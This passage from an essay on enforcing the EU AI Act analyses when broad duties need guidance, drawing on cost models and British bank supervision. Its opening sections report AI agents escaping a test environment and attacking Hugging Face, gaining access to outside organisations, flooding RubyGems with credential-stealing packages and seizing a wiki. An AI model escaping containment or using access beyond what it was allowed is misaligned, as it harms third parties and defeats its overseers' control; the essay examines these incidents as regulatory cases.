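The duties applied from August 2, 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for another year. Models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. During 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the Act. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) reported that rules for AI systems in high-risk uses would start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The enforcement date for general-purpose models did not move, and since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and have a model taken off the market.

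Weeks before these powers began, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident involved about 1,200 agents, or copies of the models working on their own, of which about 700 took part in the attack. Anthropic and Google later disclosed that their models had each gained access to three outside organisations during tests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*; Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

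The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. They included extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative before August and took the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to have their documents ready. The Office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

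Constantin, citing Euronews, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In November the Commission asked the two companies for more. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. Such questions guide the company that receives them by showing what the regulator thinks a good answer should contain. Other developers learn much less unless somebody publishes the questions.

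The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that this exemption places the companies' tests outside the Commission's authority. But Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks from the "development" of a model, and requires providers to carry out adversarial testing. Some legal scholars reconcile the provisions by arguing that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, although the Commission can't enforce the duty until launch. Even on that view, a model that a company builds solely for its own use might be exempt. OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

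Staffing is another constraint, because a Model Report is useful to a regulator only if somebody has the time and skill to find what is wrong with it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In November, several civil society groups urged EU leaders to use their full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. The groups also pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check those claims.

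### Whether a cyberattack is a serious incident

The Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap between the Act and its guidance. Providers must report "serious incidents", and the Act defines these by their results. As quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, the definition covers an incident or malfunction of "an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
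- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems, meaning finished applications, before they added duties on the underlying models. They then used the same term in Article 55 without adapting it. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that, of the harms listed, only harm to property could plausibly cover the attack on Hugging Face. Yet "property" here appears to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none, so on a literal reading OpenAI did not have to report it.

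Paragraph 103 of the Commission's guidelines extends the term "serious incident" to serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure, including "(self-)exfiltration", in which a person or the model itself copies the model's weights out of a secure environment. The code of practice has a similar provision and adds reporting deadlines. A signatory must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in such a breach, compared with two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death.

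Bastians and Herbosch defend the broader reading. The reporting duty exists to inform regulators of systemic risks they can't observe themselves, and a definition that left out most cyberattacks would defeat that purpose. The Court of Justice also interprets provisions in light of their context and objectives as well as their wording. It would be odd if a developer had to assess the risk of its model attacking computer networks but did not have to report such an attack.

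The case for the narrow reading is that the Parliament and the Council, which made the law, left cybersecurity breaches off their agreed list of four outcomes, even though they put a separate duty on cybersecurity in the same article. The definition has to be adapted somewhat, because it refers to systems and Article 55 concerns models. But reading "system" to include a model is a smaller step than adding a fifth kind of harm. A company facing a fine of up to 3% of its turnover could reasonably object that a non-binding document had created the offence.

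Even the guidance is open to interpretation. A breach "related to the model" might mean an attack on the model, by the model, or both. Bastians and Herbosch favour the wider meaning, because a model that copies itself out of a secure environment is itself the attacker, and because the code's provision depends on whether the model's involvement led to the breach. Neither document defines how serious a breach must be.

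OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but not an earlier incident, in May 2026, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages. According to Bastians and Herbosch, some of these packages tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not reported the incident, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggested that the company might be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly. OpenAI's own account offers another explanation. The company said that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

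In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as an improvised forum. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, wrote that the company had reported this to the Commission, while Euractiv wrote that it had not. Euractiv had questioned the Commission directly, so its account is probably more reliable. More usefully, Hennis, who works for a training company, points out that the Act never mentions near misses, but signatories have agreed to consider them when identifying risks and deciding whether to revise their frameworks and Model Reports. They don't have to report each one to the AI Office.

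The legal position therefore differs between companies. OpenAI has promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches, and the Commission can cite that promise against OpenAI when assessing its compliance. Meta has made no such promise, so a dispute over the same kind of attack would depend on the Act's definition alone.

Bastians and Herbosch want the AI Office to amend its guidelines to confirm that attacks by a model count as reportable incidents, and to clarify when developers should report near misses. They also suggest rewarding companies that report every incident with lighter enforcement, since the code already states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. With new guidelines, developers would know what the Commission expected of them. But if a company appealed against a fine for failing to report, the Court of Justice would still have to decide whether the Act's definition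 covered the attack.

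## When it pays to settle the meaning in advance

If no official decides what a broad duty requires before a developer releases a model, the developer's staff must decide at the time, and a court may have to decide again afterwards. Legal scholars have analysed the choice of when to settle the meaning as a problem of cost. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, which get their content before anyone acts, from standards, which get it afterwards. "Standards" is the usual American term for principles.

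Rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers have to work out in advance what people should do. Standards usually cost more to use, because each person has to work out what the standard means before acting, and an adjudicator later has to apply it to what happened. Kaplow added that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. How detailed a law is and when its meaning is settled are separate matters. A court judging whether a driver's speed was reasonable might consider only the weather, or also the traffic, the tyres and the driver's eyesight, but either way the driver gets the court's answer only after the journey.

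### A simple cost model

The main trade-off in Kaplow's analysis fits into one formula:

Total cost = cost of writing the text + (number of decisions × cost of applying the text to each)

A decision here is any occasion when someone has to apply the text, such as when a developer judges whether a model is safe enough to release. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Text | Writing | Each decision | Total, 12 decisions | Total, 48 decisions | Total, 100 decisions |
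|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare principle | 2 | 0.7 | 10.4 | 35.6 | 72 |
| Principle with guidance | 8 | 0.3 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 38 |
| Rule | 20 | 0.1 | 21.2 | 24.8 | 30 |

Adding guidance to the principle costs $6 million up front and saves $0.4 million per decision, so it pays for itself after 15 decisions. The rule costs $12 million more to write than the principle with guidance and saves a further $0.2 million per decision, so it becomes cheaper only after 60. Between 15 and 60 decisions, the principle with guidance is the cheapest option. If developers release 48 models a year and each release takes one decision, it is the cheapest option over a year.

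That result assumes the text lasts a year. If new training methods make it obsolete after three months, it covers only 12 decisions, and the bare principle is $1.2 million cheaper. At four releases a month, guidance has to last nearly four months to be worth writing, and a rule has to last fifteen months to be cheaper than guidance.

However, a regulator can revise its existing guidance instead of starting over each time. If the first version cost $6 million and the regulator revised it every three months, guidance would still cost less over a year than the bare principle, provided each revision cost less than $4.4 million. The cost of revising guidance therefore matters almost as much as the cost of drafting it. By this measure, Britain's approved codes suit a fast-changing subject less well than HSE's ordinary guidance, which is easier to revise.

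The formula adds up costs that fall on different people. The state pays for most of the writing, while developers, regulators and courts pay for the applying. A legislature that enacts a bare principle instead of a rule saves $18 million, but over 48 decisions others pay $33.6 million instead of $4.8 million. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) points out that agreement becomes harder to reach as the number of people drafting a law grows and their values diverge. Legislatures can therefore be expected to favour vague wording despite the higher total cost, especially when a smaller group will settle its meaning later.

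### How precise a duty should be

Diver's main example came from an American rule that barred pilots from commercial flights once they turned sixty. A lawmaker who wants pilots to retire when they become too dangerous could write that rule, ban any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", or write tables that disqualify pilots according to factors such as age, experience, blood pressure and eyesight.

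Diver judged such texts by three qualities. A text is transparent if its words have a settled meaning among the people who use them, accessible if they can apply it easily, and congruent if it produces the results the lawmaker wanted. The age limit is very transparent, but it grounds safe pilots of sixty-one and may let dangerous ones of fifty-five keep flying. The ban on unreasonable risk seems to match the purpose, but people will disagree about what it means. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they are laborious to use. Adding exceptions to the age limit doesn't avoid the problem, because the lawmaker then has to define "healthy enough" for an exception.

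The best balance varies from one duty to another. Diver favoured transparent rules for offences that are easy to hide, such as unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals, and for agencies that handle large numbers of disputes. Standards for granting licences tend to be vaguer, because a licensing decision is usually a prediction about a large and complicated matter, which a simple test will often get wrong.

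Frontier AI laws contain duties of both kinds. A developer can easily conceal a cyberattack by its own model, so Diver's reasoning supports precise wording on which attacks it must report and by when. Deciding to release a model is closer to a licensing decision, even where no official has to approve it, because the developer is predicting what thousands or millions of people will do with it. The case for a broad duty is stronger there.

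### The cost of mistakes

The simple formula leaves out the cost of wrong decisions, which Diver included. Making a text more precise can replace "errors of misapplication", where people misapply a vague text, with "errors of misspecification", where the text itself requires the wrong thing.

Mistakes can easily reverse the result for a text that lasts three months. Suppose that a wrong decision costs $10 million on average, and that developers decide wrongly 3% of the time under the bare principle but 1% of the time with guidance. Over 12 decisions, the total cost including mistakes is then $14 million under the bare principle and $12.8 million with guidance.

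Drafting costs hardly matter when the risks are catastrophic. Guidance that lowered the chance of a $1 billion accident by one in 10,000 per release would save $100,000 per release on average, enough to cover the $1.2 million difference over 12 releases. But bad guidance could raise the chance by as much. It could also lead every developer to make the same mistake, whereas developers interpreting a bare principle separately would probably make different ones. A regulator that doesn't yet know which safety tests work may do harm by recommending one.

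The size of the possible harm also makes it risky to leave the meaning to the courts. In an ordinary commercial dispute, a late ruling can still compensate the injured party and guide everyone else, but no ruling can undo a large loss of life. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also only a thousandth of the damage in a billion-dollar incident. This is a reason to settle the meaning before release, though a supervisor could do that by questioning the developer instead of publishing a text.

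### Precise texts that miss their purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, examines laws that rely on a proxy, meaning a term or measurement that stands in for what lawmakers care about. For example, lawmakers might ban vehicles from a park to keep the air clean, but the ban would needlessly exclude electric cars and still allow a diesel generator. Governance misspecification occurs when the proxy never served the law's purpose or no longer does. It is especially likely when lawmakers regulate a new technology.

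In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of supercomputers that other countries might use to design missiles or nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could perform each second, and in 1991 the limit was 195 million. Computers improved so quickly that officials raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, when it reached 85 billion. By then anyone could link cheaper machines into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept the same measure until 2006.

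Laws on frontier AI use a similar proxy, the amount of computing used to train a model. The threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53 also appeared in a 2023 executive order by President Biden. Such a threshold becomes a worse proxy over time. Cheaper computing lets more companies cross it with fairly ordinary models, and better training methods let a model below it do what once required a model above it. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5.

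Suppose that the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 4 × 10^25 in two years, and the law would no longer cover it, although it would be just as dangerous. Distillation, which Curl discussed, has the same effect immediately.

Guidance can do little to fix an outdated number, because a number has no vague wording to interpret. American courts had the same problem with a precise definition in a 1992 law on home recording. Congress had expected digital tape recorders to become common, and its definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court ruled for the maker because the wording was plain, though it acknowledged that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

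Precise rules can still work if someone has the power to change them quickly. After the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that fell within the limits. A year later, the Commerce Department announced new limits that took effect in less than a week. The article recommends giving agencies such powers, reviewing thresholds often and stating a law's purpose in its text. But according to the article itself, agencies often treat reviews as a formality, and there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work. It also says that some computing threshold is almost certainly necessary, which seems right because a company must be able to tell whether a law covers it. In California, however, only the legislature can change that threshold.

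A broad duty can catch conduct that nobody foresaw. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) gives the example of five Citigroup traders in London. They used a program they had built to sell €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, which disrupted several markets for days, and then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. No specific rule prohibited this. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, instead relied on two general principles, which required firms to act with due care and to manage their business and its risks responsibly. It fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profits.

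### Black's paradoxes

In Kaplow's analysis, the cost of applying a law depends largely on whether its content was settled in advance. Black argued that certainty comes from how people interpret a text, and that a principle is certain if firms, the regulator and any court or tribunal agree on what it means. Principles can therefore have opposite effects in different institutions, or even in different parts of one firm, and Black described seven such paradoxes.

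Two of them concern understanding. A principle may make the regulator's aims clearer to a chief executive while making the law harder for the company's lawyers to interpret. A principle also communicates the purpose behind a requirement, but it can hinder communication between the regulator and firms.

The paradoxes of compliance and enforcement affect behaviour more directly. Principles leave firms free to find new ways to comply, but a firm that doesn't know what the regulator will accept may stick to conventional methods. Regulators may also interpret principles cautiously, particularly when politicians don't support tough enforcement. Black calls the chance that a regulator will reject a firm's reading "interpretive risk". If a regulator punishes every mistaken reading, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves, and the system will stop being principles-based.

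A bank that is nervous about a duty to treat customers fairly will probably do more than it has to, but under California's SB 53, the same caution could lead an AI developer to commit itself to less. The developer writes the framework that it must then obey, so its lawyers can reduce interpretive risk by making fewer promises or wording them more loosely.

Two other paradoxes arise inside firms. Principles give a firm's compliance staff more responsibility but can overload them. Black cited research suggesting that compliance systems were the least developed part of financial institutions' internal controls. Principles can also encourage an ethical culture, but they require firms to decide which compliance risks deserve the most attention, and that calculating approach can stifle that culture.

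The last paradox is that principles can help a regulator and firms trust each other, but the system can't work unless they already do. Firms need to believe that the regulator will apply the principles predictably, and the regulator needs to believe that firms are trying to do more than the minimum. Black thought detailed rules would not necessarily avoid many of these problems.

Black also distinguished between having principles in the law and putting them into practice. The second requires the regulator and firms to discuss repeatedly what a duty means in particular circumstances, with firms thinking the duty through and the regulator giving clear guidance. California has the principles but no official whose job is to hold such discussions about the contents of a framework. The EU's AI Office is better placed to hold them because it receives Model Reports and can ask questions about them.

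### Interpretive communities

An interpretive community is a group whose shared reading gives a vague text a settled meaning. In Diver's pilot example, if everyone in aviation understood "unreasonable risk of accident" to mean "older than sixty", the vague wording would be as transparent as the age limit. Black suggested that regulators can build such communities by publishing guidance or running programmes like the FSA's work with firms on what treating customers fairly meant.

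The leading AI developers have some of what a community needs. There are few of them, and they know one another's published methods. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Most large Western developers have signed the EU's code and can discuss it in the taskforce that the AI Office chairs. They would probably agree on what an evaluation for dangerous capabilities is and whether a particular one was badly run.

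There is less sign of agreement on how much risk is acceptable or how cautious a developer should be when its tests are inconclusive. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and the Midas Project interpreted the same framework in opposite ways. Competition makes agreement harder, since a strict reading might delay one company's release but not another's. Developers also keep much of the relevant evidence to themselves.

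Even if the developers did agree, they would be a community of regulated firms. A new regulator with few technical staff might adopt their reading because it had none of its own, which would settle the meaning in the industry's favour. Judges are outside that community. Black noted that courts played only a small part in the FSA's enforcement, while American courts are heavily involved in financial cases. Under SB 53, a Californian judge who had never seen a frontier AI framework might have the final say on one.

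Diver proposed an experiment that could test how far people read a rule the same way. Researchers would give people the same hypothetical cases and measure how often their answers agreed, how often they matched what the lawmaker wanted, and how long each person took. For frontier AI, researchers could give the same twenty invented Model Reports to safety staff at several developers, to officials and to independent experts, and ask each person whether the release should go ahead. If developers agreed with one another but not with the officials, guidance would have to do more than define technical terms.

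### Braithwaite's theory of legal certainty

Braithwaite (2002), in *Rules and Principles*, argued that principles sacrifice certainty for flexibility only in some subjects, though lawyers commonly assume they do so in general. Rules are more certain when the conduct is simple and stable and no great economic interests are involved, as with a speed limit. Principles tend to be more certain when the conduct is complex, changing and worth a lot of money.

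Well-advised companies look for gaps in rules. Black's example is a rule requiring brokers to carry out any order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. A broker could escape it by combining small orders into larger ones. A provision against combining orders would then need definitions and exceptions, which create new gaps and inconsistencies. *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design* likewise concludes that, beyond a certain point, more complexity makes legal requirements less certain. A duty to treat customers fairly is harder to evade, though two honest people may still disagree about what it requires.

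Braithwaite concluded that binding principles backed by non-binding rules should be even more certain than principles alone, and most certain when regulators and firms regularly discuss them and come to see cases in similar ways. Firms can learn from the rules what will normally be enough, while the binding principle stops them from exploiting the rules' wording. In support, Braithwaite cited research finding that Australian nursing home inspectors largely agreed with one another when applying broad standards.

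This theory changes the numbers in the cost model. Suppose that regular discussion lowers the cost of applying the bare principle from $0.7 million to $0.4 million per decision, with the other figures unchanged. At 48 decisions a year, the bare principle would cost $21.2 million and the principle with guidance $22.4 million. A regulator could then do without guidance only if a year of discussions with every developer cost less than the $1.2 million difference. That is unlikely, because officials would need enough technical skill to challenge the companies' experts. Discussion could also make guidance cheaper to apply, so the two probably work better together.

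Frontier AI fits Braithwaite's description of a subject suited to principles, since it is complex, changes quickly and involves enormous sums of money. But the regular discussion that the theory relies on has only recently begun in the EU, and California has no official forum for it.

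## How financial supervisors have worked with broad principles

British financial regulators have tried for more than twenty years to make broad duties work through regular discussion with firms. Most of that discussion takes place during supervision, when a regulator examines a firm's conduct before alleging any breach. A principle has little effect on a bank until a supervisor asks what the bank is doing to follow it, studies the answer and asks again. Its effect therefore depends on the supervisor's staff, access to information and willingness to overrule the bank's managers. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) was short of all three before the 2007–2008 financial crisis.

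### How a principle reaches a bank

The FSA, which regulated British finance from 2001 to 2013, had eleven Principles for Businesses, each a sentence or two long. Principle 4 required a firm to maintain adequate financial resources. Principle 6 required it to pay due regard to its customers' interests and treat them fairly. Principle 11 required it to be open with its regulators and tell the FSA anything the FSA would reasonably expect to know. The principles had the legal status of rules, so the FSA could fine a firm for breaching one, as it did with Citigroup.

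The FSA also had a large Handbook of detailed requirements. In 2006 its chief executive, John Tiner, called the result "an unhappy alliance of high level principles and detailed rules and guidance". In April 2007 the FSA publicly committed to rely more on principles, concentrate on the outcomes it wanted, and leave more decisions about how to achieve them to firms' senior managers.

The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) examines the regulator's own work as well as the bank's, and describes how supervisors were meant to turn such aims into demands. They assessed a large bank about every two years and scored each risk by multiplying its potential harm by its probability. They then wrote to the bank's board about the main risks and attached a list of actions, called a risk mitigation programme. Between assessments they held scheduled meetings with senior managers, which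 the FSA called "close and continuous" supervision. A separate department checked the bank's regular returns on capital and liquidity, and alerted the supervisors if it found a breach.

The FSA's programme on treating customers fairly shows how specific a one-sentence principle could become through this process. By the end of March 2008, firms needed ways to measure whether they were treating customers fairly, and by the end of December they had to demonstrate, with a large body of evidence, that they consistently did so. Supervisors read internal documents and visited firms to check each stage of a product's life, from design to after-sales service.

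From 2006, the FSA offered firms a "regulatory dividend". A firm that was well managed and open with its supervisors could expect less frequent assessments, fewer required actions or even lower capital requirements. This was meant to reward good behaviour and free supervisors to concentrate on riskier firms. But the FSA later concluded that it had been rewarding firms for cooperation and adequate controls that it should have treated as the minimum. The dividend also meant that supervisors had less contact with firms they thought well of, which made it harder for them to discover when they had misjudged one.

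### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a mortgage bank that funded much of its lending by borrowing from financial markets instead of from savers. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could not replace the money, and in September its customers queued to withdraw their savings. The FSA's internal auditors then reviewed how the agency had supervised the bank, and the FSA published a summary of their review in March 2008.

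Between January 2005 and August 9, 2007, supervisors held eight "close and continuous" meetings with Northern Rock. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that none took place in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five of the eight were on a single day, and two were by telephone. The five largest retail banks had an average of 43 meetings each in 2007 up to the same date. Northern Rock was also the only firm in the FSA's "high impact" group without a risk mitigation programme.

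The staff responsible for Northern Rock changed repeatedly, including three heads of department, and often had the wrong expertise. Until February 2007, teams that mainly dealt with insurance companies supervised the bank. *FSA's many failings* (Pollock, 2008) reports that the department overseeing big banks had lost 20 staff in four years while its workload grew. Northern Rock's supervisors proposed a full assessment every two years, but their managers chose every three. The FSA didn't require supervisors to analyse the bank's finances in detail, which might have shown how unusual its funding was.

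The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) explains that the information given to a risk panel in February 2006 met the FSA's requirements, but the auditors could not tell whether the analysis behind it was sound because nobody had kept formal records of key meetings. For the meetings in April 2007, the auditors found five agendas and a typed record of part of one meeting. Missing records do more damage under a principle than under a rule. An official who takes over a case can check a bank's figures against a numerical limit, but can't tell what "adequate" has meant for that bank without knowing what earlier supervisors asked for and accepted.

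The FSA's board confirmed its support for "outcomes-focused, more principles-based regulation" in the press release reproduced in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, and promised more staff, better training and regular checks on supervisors. It also said that acceptable supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome. The FSA had an interest in saying this, but the failure of a much larger bank seven months later suggests that it was probably right.

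### The Royal Bank of Scotland

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) ran out of funding in October 2008, and the government put in £45.5 billion to prevent its collapse. Its supervisors had been far more active than Northern Rock's. From January 2005 until the bank failed, they held 511 meetings with RBS, or about eleven a month, compared with an average of 472 for its peers. Only 119 of these were close and continuous meetings, against a peer average of 204. The FSA's inquiry found that, with one exception, the supervisors had largely done what their managers expected of them, and the main problem was those expectations.

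The FSA had seven people supervising RBS in early 2005 and the equivalent of four and a half in October 2007, when RBS was completing its purchase of much of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. RBS operated in more than 50 countries and employed 226,400 people by the end of that year. From February 2007 one official covered the investment banking of both RBS and Barclays. After that official left in September, a colleague covered the work as well as their own until the FSA found a replacement at the end of the following April. By June 2011 the FSA had 23 people supervising RBS alone.

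Supervisors did notice some of the right problems. In 2005 they worried about how much RBS was lending on commercial property and considered capping its commercial lending. They decided that growth targets were a matter for the bank's executives and board, and instead asked RBS to improve its tests of how it would cope with a severe downturn. RBS appeared to make little progress, but the supervisors did not reconsider a cap. The FSA also sent a draft of its 2005 assessment letter to RBS's chief executive, who proposed changes. The inquiry thought the FSA should have refused two of them, one of which may have weakened the letter's warning to the board about the risks in corporate lending.

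RBS received the regulatory dividend in 2006 and again in 2007. The 2007 letter was dated October 25, about six weeks after the run on Northern Rock and just after the ABN AMRO purchase. In it, supervisors told RBS that they could rely more on the bank's own controls, and they listed 16 issues for action, compared with 42 in 2005. They expressly left out the risks of the purchase, which they planned to assess in the second half of 2008. RBS hadn't needed the FSA's approval to bid for ABN AMRO.

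After RBS failed, the FSA's lawyers considered whether they could punish anyone for its purchase of ABN AMRO. RBS had bid with very little private information about the bank, just "two lever arch folders and a CD". The inquiry called this clearly inadequate for the risks involved, but the lawyers saw minimal chance of winning a case. No code or standard set out how thoroughly a bank should investigate a takeover target, although banks did have industry-written guidance on money laundering. A judge would have had to decide what was reasonable at the time, and RBS could have argued that its checks were typical of contested takeovers, as indeed they were.

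Guidance might have given the lawyers a standard to measure RBS against, but RBS would probably have met it if the FSA had written it in 2006 by describing normal practice. Useful guidance would have had to explain why a very large bank should investigate more thoroughly than other bidders, and someone at the FSA would have had to think of that before the bid. The inquiry instead recommended that major bank acquisitions require the regulator's formal approval. This would combine a precise rule about when a bank must seek approval with a broad judgment about whether the risks are acceptable.

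### The change of approach in 2009

The FSA's *Turner Review* (2009), by its new chairman, Adair Turner, called for supervision that was "more intrusive and more systemic". It traced the failures to the beliefs that markets largely corrected themselves, that senior managers were better placed than regulators to manage a firm's risks, and that open markets protected customers better than direct intervention did.

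Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said in a speech on March 12, 2009 that "a principles-based approach does not work with participants who have no principles", as quoted by Compliance Week. The practical changes he described were mostly about the regulator, although the remark suggests that the problem was dishonest bankers. The FSA had not previously seen it as its job to question a bank's overall strategy. According to *People should be frightened of FSA, says Sants*, it would now "make judgments on the judgments of senior management" and act if those decisions threatened its objectives. MPA's *FSA gets tough* quotes Sants's plan to hire 280 extra specialists and supervisors by the end of the year, which would increase supervisory capacity by 30%.

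Sants kept using principles, though some reports at the time implied that he had abandoned them. He said that the FSA had "significantly modified" its approach and that operating on principles alone was "illusory". Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* (2009) records that one reason was that European lawmakers preferred rules, and another was that some areas needed them, including the requirements meant to keep banks solvent.

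### Principles, supervision and capital

*Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (Ford, 2010) disputes the conclusion that principles failed and rules would have worked. Ford argues that before the crisis, regulators slid from principles-based regulation into self-regulation without changing the legal text. A principles-based regulator leaves firms to work out many of the details but takes part in deciding what the principle means, while under self-regulation the firms decide alone.

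RBS's capital requirements support Ford's distinction because they were numerical. A bank's capital is the money that comes from its shareholders and retained profits, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders suffer any. International rules let RBS operate with very little of it. The FSA estimated that at the end of 2007 RBS had about £2 of best-quality capital for every £100 of assets, weighted by risk and using the stricter definition of capital that regulators adopted after the crisis. The later rules required a bank like RBS to hold at least £9.50 in normal times or face limits on its dividends, and the FSA concluded that RBS could not have launched its bid for ABN AMRO under them.

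The capital rules were therefore precise but wrong, which Diver called an error of misspecification. More rules of the same kind would not have helped. Supervisors spent much of 2006 and 2007 checking the complicated models that banks would use to calculate their capital under a new version of those rules, and the FSA later judged that this work had not made RBS safer. The rule on liquidity, a bank's ability to pay its debts when they fall due, was also badly flawed. It concentrated on sterling, although RBS borrowed heavily in other currencies. The FSA's Handbook included guidance that supervisors should consider monitoring foreign-currency business, but they did not act on it for most of the period.

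Principles still contributed to what went wrong. The FSA merged its RBS and Barclays teams around the time it decided to rely more on principles and on firms' own managers. Its inquiry found that the small team could do the job as the FSA then defined it, because the job relied so heavily on the bank. Leaving the details to firms made it easier to justify having few supervisors. Ford acknowledges that talk of principles had become tied to talk of efficiency and lighter burdens as countries competed to attract financial firms.

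Politicians encouraged this. In the same month of 2005, Gordon Brown, then chancellor, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch", and Tony Blair, the prime minister, complained that the FSA was heavy-handed. The FSA's chairman reassured Blair that it had only six people supervising HSBC. Just one of the 61 major topics that the FSA's board discussed between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned whether banks were sound. The board gave much of its attention instead to the treatment of customers, the subject of the FSA's best-known principle.

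Ford also argues that the United States, with its more rules-based system, fared no better than Britain. Ford's main American example weakens this comparison. It is a programme in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks calculate their capital from their own risk models. Seven staff oversaw five firms and completed no inspections in 18 months. The SEC had delegated the details to the banks, much as the FSA had, so the programme is better evidence about unsupervised delegation than about rules.

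Ford defends principles "properly understood", which raises a further difficulty. If principles-based regulation by definition includes a capable and sceptical regulator, every failure can be explained as a failure to practise it. Legislators have to choose a system for the regulator they are likely to get. Ford partly accepts this, and warns against designing a regime too complex for its actual staff to run.

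### Where principles have worked

Ford concludes from the crisis that a regulator needs enough staff, reliable information about firms, the ability to analyse that information independently, and scepticism about what the industry says. These requirements depend on one another. The FSA could obtain almost any document from RBS, but a team of five could not analyse the finances of such a large bank. A larger team would also have been less effective if its managers still believed that a bank's strategy was its own business.

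Scepticism is the hardest of these to secure. Regulators need staff who know the industry, and many of those staff will have worked in it. Ford worries less about corruption than about officials who see markets as bankers do and so overlook the same things. Ford suggests bringing in people from outside the industry and its usual circle of experts.

Firms' own incentives also matter. In 2004, British Columbia's securities regulator compared detailed Canadian rules on how brokers should supervise customers' accounts with a proposed duty to maintain "an effective system". The rules required daily and monthly reviews of transactions. Four firms said these reviews duplicated other work and were poor at detecting abuse that appeared only as a pattern over time. All four had already built their own systems alongside the required ones because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations.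 The study concluded that the broad duty would protect investors better and cost less. It relied heavily on the firms' opinions, although the firms had spent money on a stricter check than the law required.

Banks that made and sold mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis passed much of the risk to the buyers, and their chief executives' pay depended on short-term earnings. Ford expects firms in that position to interpret a broad term a little more loosely each year, especially in a boom, when cautious firms lose business to bolder ones. A principle can restrain them only if somebody outside the firm challenges their interpretation.

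Some requirements should therefore have a fixed minimum. Ford proposes treating capital requirements as "prophylactic" rules, which are deliberately simple and somewhat too strict, and stay in place until regulators can show that a more flexible method protects the public equally well. Banks under stricter capital rules did better in the autumn of 2008. Canada's banks were a common example, although Ford also cites research that attributed their performance more to their large base of insured household deposits. The argument for a fixed minimum doesn't depend on Canada. A regulator can usually correct a mistaken judgment about whether an advertisement is fair, but it may discover that it misjudged a large bank's capital only when the bank fails.

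The British and Canadian cases suggest that principles worked best when supervisors could see what firms were doing and had the skill and backing to challenge it, when firms had their own reasons to meet the principles' aims, and when mistakes were small enough to correct. Citigroup's bond trades met most of these conditions, while RBS's purchase of ABN AMRO met hardly any. Citigroup's trades were visible, other traders complained, and the FSA was judging conduct that had already happened.

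### The Consumer Duty

After the government split up the FSA in 2013, the FCA began regulating how firms treat customers. It inherited the principle of treating customers fairly. Courts had already confirmed, in a dispute over payment protection insurance, that the principles applied alongside detailed rules. In July 2023, the FCA introduced a more demanding principle, the Consumer Duty, under which a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". It replaced the older principle for most retail business. A year later, the FCA extended it to products no longer on sale.

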